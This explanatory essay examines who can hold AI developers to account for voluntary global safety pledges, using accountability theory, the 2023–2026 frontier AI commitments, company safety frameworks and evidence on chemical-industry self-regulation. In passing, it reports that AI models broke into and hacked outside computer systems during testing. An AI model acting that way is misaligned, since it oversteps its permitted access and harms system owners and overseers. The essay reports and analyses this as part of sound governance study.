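# Who Can Hold Global AI Commitments to Account?

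## What is a commitment beyond one's jurisdiction, and what would hold its maker to it?

A commitment beyond one's jurisdiction is a public promise about people, places or conduct over which the promiser has no recognised legal authority. Jurisdiction is the authority to make rules for people, judge them, or enforce rulings against them. States have it over their own territory and, within limits, over their citizens abroad. Companies have none, although they can direct their staff and set terms for their customers. Both still make promises on behalf of "the world" or "humanity", and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often do so. The claimed scope of such a promise, meaning the people, places or conduct it supposedly covers or serves, is much wider than the promiser's authority.

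For example, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, says on its web page *Safety at every step* that it believes AI can improve life for everyone, "which means making it safe for everyone". Most people live outside the United States and cannot vote for the officials who oversee OpenAI. Many have no contract with the company because they have never used its products.

### Three kinds of claimed scope

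When a company promises safety for everyone, the promise can concern its own conduct, the people it says it serves, or what other companies do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers all three in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI commits in its Charter to do the research that would make AGI safe and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity. These are promises about its own conduct, wherever the effects fall. OpenAI can keep or break them by itself, so a breach is fairly easy to attribute to it. Enforcing them from abroad is harder, because the company holds most of the evidence and someone harmed in Nairobi must rely either on American authorities or on whatever power Kenya has over a foreign firm.

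OpenAI also writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another party's interests ahead of its own, as a trustee does for the beneficiary of a trust. An ordinary trust has a named beneficiary who can go to court, but humanity has no representative, and its members disagree about what would benefit them. Even an obvious breach may therefore leave nobody with a recognised right to object.

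A commitment can also depend on the conduct of others. OpenAI has committed to driving "the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community, but it cannot order its rivals to adopt anything. If they ignore the research, an outside judge could fairly assess only how hard OpenAI tried, and OpenAI could easily claim to have tried hard.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), warns of AI models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. Suppose someone creates one with a model's help. If the model was OpenAI's, the company would have to explain its own safeguards. If it was a competitor's, OpenAI may have kept every promise about its own behaviour, even though people everywhere did not get the safety it spoke of.

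### Why publishing a report is not enough

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, which he could demand because he ruled them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, recounts this history and then gives the definition that made it a common reference point. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public bodies, so applying his definition to a private company extends it, but the relationship he describes doesn't require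 the actor to be a public body.

A published report covers only the first steps in this definition. In February 2025, for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) issued an update on its voluntary commitments. The company described its teams for forecasting dangerous capabilities and monitoring use, and restated a rule that it could continue developing a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. The update gives an account of OpenAI's conduct, but publication alone does not make any particular body responsible for examining that account, oblige OpenAI to answer questions, or penalize it for a bad answer. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum".

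A defender of voluntary reporting could still find some support in Bovens. He allows that an obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, and that the consequences may be only bad publicity. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under the publicity that followed allegations of nepotism and corruption. On this reading, a company that publishes a report, takes hostile questions from the press and suffers for its answers is accountable to some degree. But the obligation is weak, because a company that reports voluntarily can usually stop. Bovens also observes that arrangements for answering to the public at large often lack any possibility of judgement or sanction, and he leaves open how many of them count as accountability.

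Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is merely providing information. The stricter definition is more useful for voluntary promises, because under the looser one a developer could count as accountable after a public discussion that changed nothing.

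### Who is entitled to call the promiser to account?

Bovens's definition leaves open who the forum should be. The political scientists Grant and Keohane distinguish two answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). Under the delegation model, those who entrusted an actor with power have the right to hold it to account. Under the participation model, the people affected by the actor's decisions have that right.

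In a democratic election, the people who confer power are largely the same people who live under its results. Outside the state, the two groups differ. Governments created and fund the World Bank, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted votes. Delegation therefore makes the bank answerable to finance ministries, while participation would make it answerable to the poor people whose lives its loans change, who may want something quite different.

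OpenAI's claim to serve humanity fits neither model well. Grant and Keohane point out that multinational firms were created without authorisation from any group even remotely representative of the world's population. The Charter's language of fiduciary duty resembles a form of delegation in which a trustee uses its own discretion and later answers to those who appointed it. But OpenAI appointed itself as trustee, and the people it claims to serve cannot remove it.

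Participation has a different problem, which is deciding who is entitled to take part. Grant and Keohane note that if being affected were enough to earn a say, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states. No law defines a world public the way national law defines a national one, and in surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. Altman's principles include the aim that democratic processes, rather than laboratories alone, should decide key questions about AI, but he does not specify whose democratic processes.

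Grant and Keohane add to Bovens's list the condition that people must generally recognise both the standard of conduct and the forum's right to apply it. By this definition, brute pressure may restrain a foreign company but does not hold it to account. The condition also exposes a weakness in promises that their maker can rewrite. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's tax filings. Those for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the 2024 filing omitted "safely". OpenAI replied that the wording had changed but the goal had not, and it still discusses safety elsewhere. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the change, argued that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither board's mission mentions it.

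### Seven ways to impose a cost

Grant and Keohane accept that there is no world public, but they identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegation. Market, peer and reputational accountability rest on participation, with different participants in each case.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor may lose | Example from Grant and Keohane |
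|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the same organisation | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over subordinates |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or office | Executive boards governing the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | States withholding their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority or, in criminal cases, liberty | The International Criminal Court |
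| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or sales | Lenders refusing to finance developing-country governments during financial crises |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Cooperation from others | A marine certification body checking Greenpeace's claims about a Shell oil installation |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and influence | Damage to American "soft power" from acting alone |

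A company can be supervised and sued in the state that chartered it. At the global level, Grant and Keohane find that only the market and reputation hold companies to account, and that both affect firms with consumer brands most. In their example, activists attacked the sportswear company Nike in the late 1990s over sweatshop labour at its contractors, although Nike had not necessarily broken any law. Reputation can therefore work where jurisdiction is missing, but it works unevenly. Grant and Keohane warn that people need power themselves to hold the powerful to account, and that the abuses that attract attention are not necessarily the worst ones.

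OpenAI's position matches this division. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. A nonprofit foundation appoints its directors and can replace them. The company adopted this structure in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, each of whom answers to the voters of one state. Investors also had leverage. Gioino reports that $6.6 billion of funding announced in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more traditional for-profit company. The investors used this credible threat of loss to change OpenAI's corporate form, but it did not enforce any promise to the world.

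### Why missing jurisdiction cuts both ways

An organization that makes a commitment beyond its jurisdiction cannot compel others to help keep it. Altman concedes this when he writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". OpenAI can restrict its own models, but it cannot make a foreign competitor test a model or a foreign government prepare for a pandemic. The company can therefore blame others when things go wrong, and sometimes it will be right to do so.

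Most of the world cannot bind whoever makes such a commitment. European attempts to apply privacy law to American AI companies, for example, have run into trouble with each part of jurisdiction.

A country's power to make rules for a foreign company can be disputed. In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches to police forces, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and Clearview appealed. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that a three-day hearing on the Commissioner's jurisdiction opened on 19 October 2026, more than four years after the fine.

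The power to judge can also fail on its own. Italy's data protection authority issued an order against OpenAI in November 2024, partly over a ChatGPT data breach in March 2023. OpenAI challenged the order before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which annulled it on grounds of jurisdiction without examining the alleged violations, so the judgment left open whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union at the time of the data breach. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the annulment a procedural defeat for the authority that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

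Even an undisputed ruling needs enforcement. Several EU authorities have fined or banned Clearview, and the company ignores them, according to noyb, a privacy campaign group that has filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The investigative outlet Solomon (2025) explains that Clearview can do this because it appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and European authorities cannot seize property in the United States. Clearview is an extreme case, since a developer with offices and paying customers in Europe has more to lose there. But these regulators were applying binding law, and a person who relies on a company's voluntary promise has a weaker legal basis for enforcement.

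### Four tests

Bovens's definition and Grant and Keohane's mechanisms reduce to four practical questions about any promise of this kind.

- Who sees a breach? Someone other than the promiser needs enough information to compare its conduct with its words.
- Who may complain? Bovens does not list complaint as a separate element. It needs its own test here because the people affected are seldom members of the forum, and they need a way to make the forum act.
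- Who judges? The forum must be able to question the promiser and reach a finding against a standard that the promiser cannot quietly change.
- What does the promiser lose? The penalty may come from someone other than the judge. Many ombudsmen can only expose a failing and recommend a remedy, leaving a parliament to apply pressure.

Grant and Keohane expected information to be the easiest of these to obtain, because publishing has become cheap and outsiders can often reveal what an organisation withholds. They considered sanctions the weak point of global accountability, since only actors with power of their own can impose them.

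## What have frontier AI developers promised, and what do the texts say about breach?

Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have signed several joint pledges, and many have also published their own safety policies. None of the main joint pledges names a body that could find a company in breach, or a penalty for breach. In 2023 companies mostly promised to make efforts. In 2024 they promised to publish a document by a fixed date, and in 2026 they promised to bring in an outside auditor.

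| Pledge | Who made it | Claimed scope | Main verbs | Deadline | Reporting duty | Judge and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American companies, and nine more by July 2024 | Mainly models stronger than any then on the market | "commit to", "work toward", "invest in", "prioritize" | None | Public reports on major new models, but not on compliance | No judge, no penalty |
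| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies from several continents, and four more later | Severe risks from the signatories' own frontier models | "will", "should", "intend", "commit not to" | February 2025, for a safety framework | Public, with exceptions for security and trade secrets | No judge, no penalty |
| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Twelve companies by December 2025 | Each company's own models | From "will stop" to "may utilize" | Each company sets its own | Varies | The company judges itself, no stated penalty |
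| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies and President Trump | The signatories' frontier models, for "the American people and the world" | "believe", "committed" | None | To a committee of the company's own board | The board committee oversees, no penalty |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House in July 2023. They would:

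- test their models with internal and external "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave;
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- invest in protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to run a stolen model;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
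- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Breaches of some of these promises are much easier to show than breaches of others. If a company releases a major model without a report on its capabilities, outsiders can see that the report is missing. A company that has promised to "work toward" sharing information breaks that promise only if it does almost nothing. The promise to help with society's greatest challenges has the widest claimed scope of the eight, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate it.

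The companies also limited their promises. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so it covered nothing then on the market. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but set no end date.

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, cite a Washington Post report that the pledge had no specific deadlines or reporting requirements. But their own objection was that the government had made the pledge less voluntary than it looked. An unnamed official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had told the Post that departing from the commitments might count as a deceptive practice. Any penalty would have come from existing consumer law, since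 the companies had not agreed to any penalties.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covered developers that no single government could regulate.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. The companies agreed to define the thresholds at which they considered a severe risk intolerable and to explain how they planned to stay below them. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

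This last promise is the strongest in any of the joint pledges, because it covers development as well as release and describes the prohibited conduct fairly clearly. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two developers could build equally dangerous models and only the one with the stricter threshold would have to stop.

The signatories also promised to be transparent with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should" share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A person in a third country would have to rely on one of those bodies.

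The deadline at least made it easy to see when a company had failed to publish a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The Seoul commitments did not make anyone responsible for pursuing the other eight.

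Developers made further voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Like the Seoul pledge, these commitments included no judge and no penalty.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

The Seoul promise covered halting both development and deployment, but the signatories left the detail to each company. METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six, including Cohere, which had neither, had written down less than they had jointly agreed to.

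The companies also differ in how firmly they word their commitments. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR noted that xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, which outsiders can check more easily than general descriptions, but a precise benchmark does not help much if the company says only that it may use it.

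OpenAI's framework sets a firm rule but still leaves much to the company's judgement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training to create a known biological threat. If OpenAI's tests show that a new model does this, the company must add safeguards before release, but it also decides when they are sufficient. A scientist who thinks the safeguards inadequate would therefore struggle to prove that OpenAI broke its rule.

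All twelve companies also address accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. These intentions do not yet amount to a forum in Bovens's sense. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, which gives some of these texts legal force that their wording lacks.

### The White House accord of September 2026

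By autumn 2026, several of these companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during testing. On 29 September, Trump met their leaders at the White House and signed an accord with them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI.

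Trump published the text on Truth Social, his social media site, and news reports have given it two titles. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both describe the same signatories and promises, so the two titles refer to one pledge. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI, so the pledge is not limited to some future technology. Trump signed an order the same day replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

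The most detailed account of the wording is Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
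2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The outside auditor is the most important addition to the earlier joint pledges. The 2023 signatories had promised external testing of models, but an auditor of controls can also examine whether a company acts on its test results. The weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it decides to check for biological risks once a year, and does so, an auditor could confirm that the control works without asking whether once a year is enough.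 Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The reporting arrangements don't match the claimed scope either. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the layers requires anyone to publish the findings, so customers, foreign governments and the public would have to trust the company's statement that an audit had gone well. They also have no procedure for asking the committee to investigate.

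A board committee can have real power inside a company because directors can overrule executives. This is a form of the hierarchical accountability that Grant and Keohane describe, and it could work well if the directors have time, expertise and accurate information. An internal team needs the same backing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, people at the company saw the danger, but nobody with the authority to act on their warnings was willing to do so.

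The signatories appealed to "a positive future for the American people and the world", but wrote only that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely. None of them took responsibility for the combined effect of six companies racing one another, or for developers elsewhere. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, made a related criticism. He told reporters that reducing the risks required legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers.

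The signatories used firmer wording about commitment itself, stating that each company was committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law required them. But they set no deadline for putting these in place, so a company that has not hired an auditor can say it is still looking for one. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, which would let the companies rewrite the standards that apply to them.

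### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Basu, compared it to "a constitution". A constitution normally assigns powers to institutions, but this accord assigned none outside the companies. Duball reports that the signatories and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A flagrant breach would still embarrass a chief executive who signed in front of the president and the press. In Grant and Keohane's terms, that is reputational accountability, and it depends on someone discovering the breach.

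Trump spoke of some outside supervision. He suggested that a committee of about ten people could watch over the enterprise, and said he would name an overseer after consulting the industry. Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Even if this group supervised the accord, the signatories did not agree to give it documents, accept its findings or pay any penalty. Its members would also answer to an American president rather than to the rest of the world, to which the accord appeals.

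The threat of legislation could have given the companies another reason to comply. They acknowledged in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. But Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, and Duball notes that he continued to oppose federal legislation. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, where an official had suggested in 2023 that breaking such a pledge might be deceptive.

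Two of the accord's signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called it "a start." Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. That is a fair argument for keeping technical requirements flexible, but a less persuasive one for leaving out a deadline or a public report, since neither would dictate how a company builds its models.

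The government's expectations were also hard for outsiders to examine. In August the White House had met leading developers to clear up confusion about how frontier models were regulated. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules were not public.

### Revision as an alternative to breach

A company that cannot or will not keep a promise can avoid breaking it by changing it first. Suppose a developer has promised to pause training if a model passes a certain danger test before adequate safeguards are ready. If the model passes in March and training continues, the developer has broken its promise, unless it deleted the promise in February.

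METR found that all twelve frameworks include provisions for updating them. These provisions are useful because the science of testing models is young and companies set their early thresholds with little experience. A company that could never revise its framework might keep running obsolete tests and miss new dangers. But a company can use the same provisions to strengthen a safeguard or to remove one that has become expensive, and no outside body has to approve either change.

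The clearest example is Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone.

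Anthropic still accepted some constraints. It promised to disclose more about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. These conditions are much harder for an outsider to assess than a test result, because they depend on what the leaders believe.

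Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Before its February revision, Anthropic had also allowed for lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

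The case for such clauses is that restraint by one company may achieve little. If a dangerous model is already on the market, a second company that withholds a similar model loses customers and influence without removing the danger. But a second dangerous model can add to the harm, for example by giving attackers another tool to try when the first one refuses. The clauses also mean that one reckless release by a company that never signed anything could loosen the obligations of several that did, when their safeguards matter most.

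Critics drew a similar conclusion about Anthropic. Chris Painter of METR warned in Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. Their criticism damaged the company's reputation but could not restore the deleted commitment.

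Anthropic had also signed the Seoul pledge, in which each company promised not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. A critic could argue that the February revision contradicted that promise. Anthropic could answer that the signatories left thresholds and procedures to each company, and that it had revised its own openly and given reasons. Both readings are plausible, and the signatories gave nobody the authority to decide between them.

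### A delay that no one required

Anthropic chose to slow down nine months after dropping its commitments to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. In September, the day before the White House signing, OpenAI had similarly halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

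These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes do more than a rule forces them to do. Anthropic accepted some commercial cost without an order from a regulator, court or auditor. The benefit may have been small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

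Anthropic also chose the delay's length and exceptions, and no outside body would have had the authority to stop it if it had started training after three weeks. Outsiders might not have known, because a company can start a training run in secret, unlike a public release.

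## When does a voluntary code change what its members do?

A short training delay like Anthropic's is fairly cheap. A two-year delay while rivals kept training would have cost far more, and the company might have decided differently. A simple rule, adapted from the economics of law enforcement, describes the choice. A company keeps a costly promise when:

**cost of keeping it < p × q × L + B**

- p is the chance that someone sees a breach.
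- q is the chance that a breach, once seen, brings a consequence.
- L is what the company then loses, such as customers, contracts or membership of a trade body.
- B is the benefit of keeping faith even if nobody would punish a breach, such as fewer accidents or staff who trust their managers.

Suppose an AI developer has promised to let outsiders test every model before release. The figures here are invented. Keeping the promise for its next model would cost $10 million in fees and delayed sales. If the developer skips the tests, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out. If someone does, there is a 5% chance of a consequence that would cost the developer $100 million. The expected penalty is therefore $2.5 million. Apart from any penalty, keeping its word is worth $2 million to the developer, so the right-hand side of the rule comes to $4.5 million. That is less than the $10 million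 cost of keeping the promise, so the developer skips the tests.

| Invented case | p | q | L | p × q × L + B | Decision when keeping the promise costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | $100 million | $4.5 million | Break it |
| Every breach is seen | 100% | 5% | $100 million | $7 million | Break it |
| The loss doubles | 50% | 5% | $200 million | $7 million | Break it |
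| A consequence is more likely | 50% | 25% | $100 million | $14.5 million | Keep it |

In this example, raising q alone to anything above 16% would reverse the decision. Perfect monitoring alone would not, because p, q and L are multiplied together and a very small q keeps the product small. A very small p has the same effect, so even a severe penalty that is certain once a breach is found deters nobody if breaches stay hidden.

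Real companies don't know these numbers precisely, and the sacrifice a promise requires can change after they make it. A promise to pause training requires little sacrifice while the dangerous model is years away, but much more once the model is nearly ready and competitors are close behind.

### Why poor performers join

Companies often write a joint code because outsiders cannot tell them apart. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

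In 1989, the main American trade association for chemical makers introduced Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to leave the work to others. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes companies that stay outside a code and still benefit when its members improve the industry's image. The companies that join a code can harm it more than these free riders do.

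Adverse selection occurs when a code attracts mainly undesirable members. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label. After a spill, for example, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks its conduct, membership requires very little of it. This protection may even make the company more careless, which economists call moral hazard.

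A label that a company can display whether or not it complies adds nothing to B in the decision rule, because it rewards companies for joining rather than for keeping the promise. Poor performers also make the label less valuable to everyone else, and Lenox suggests that a clean company might harm its own reputation by joining them.

Trade associations have few ways to make members follow a voluntary code. Fines and collective boycotts can breach competition law, and a member that dislikes a penalty can resign. That leaves expulsion, which deters members only if they value membership.

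### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed this reasoning into a theory of voluntary programmes as clubs. In economics, a club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up and that it can deny to outsiders. Members of a voluntary programme share the good reputation of its label, and in return they do things that the law does not require.

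The theory focuses on two choices in a club's design: how strict to make the standards and how to stop members from shirking. Strict standards make the label more credible but deter companies from joining. Lenient ones attract many members, but outsiders learn little from the label. To stop shirking, a club can use outside audits, public disclosure of the results, and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords."

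Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits but does not require companies to publish the findings. In a 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. Well-run facilities may be more likely to join, so they used statistical methods to correct for this, and the causal claim depends on how well that correction worked. Audits also vary in quality. An experiment in India showed that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect do not choose and pay them.

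### Responsible Care without an "iron fist"

In its first decade, Responsible Care had no working version of any of Potoski and Prakash's "swords". Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed procedures and let members decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

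Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for doing so.

Some scholars thought that a voluntary code might work without sanctions. Executives could embarrass laggards at meetings, new members could absorb the values of older ones, and companies could learn from one another how to cut pollution more cheaply. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether any of this had worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500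 companies, 130 of which took part in Responsible Care in 1990.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level. This let them compare facilities of different sizes, in cleaner and dirtier lines of business.

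Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Membership was also more common among large companies, well-known ones and those in dirtier parts of the industry, which had more to lose from a bad collective reputation. There was no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving over time.

Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the basic comparison. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox tracked changes within each company over time, which removed fixed differences between companies. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this second test had little power to detect a difference. The evidence is correlational. It doesn't support the idea that membership sped up improvement, and only weakly supports the idea that membership slowed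 it down.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members began to improve faster after Responsible Care started, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies outside it. If so, a voluntary code can change how non-members behave without changing how its members do.

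### More pollution, fewer accidents

One objection to King and Lenox's comparison is that members and non-members were different kinds of company. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of an article published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this could bias the results in either direction. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Companies that were going to cut pollution anyway might have joined for the credit, which would make it look better. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted some of the data King and Lenox had used to adjust for changes in output. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of its new output to its old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

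They addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect the outcome. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there that follows from the added incentive to join can be attributed to membership.

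The final estimates cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. This causal estimate assumes that cleaner methods do not spread between plants in the same company. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier draft found no reduction on average, and several versions of its analysis showed an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee.

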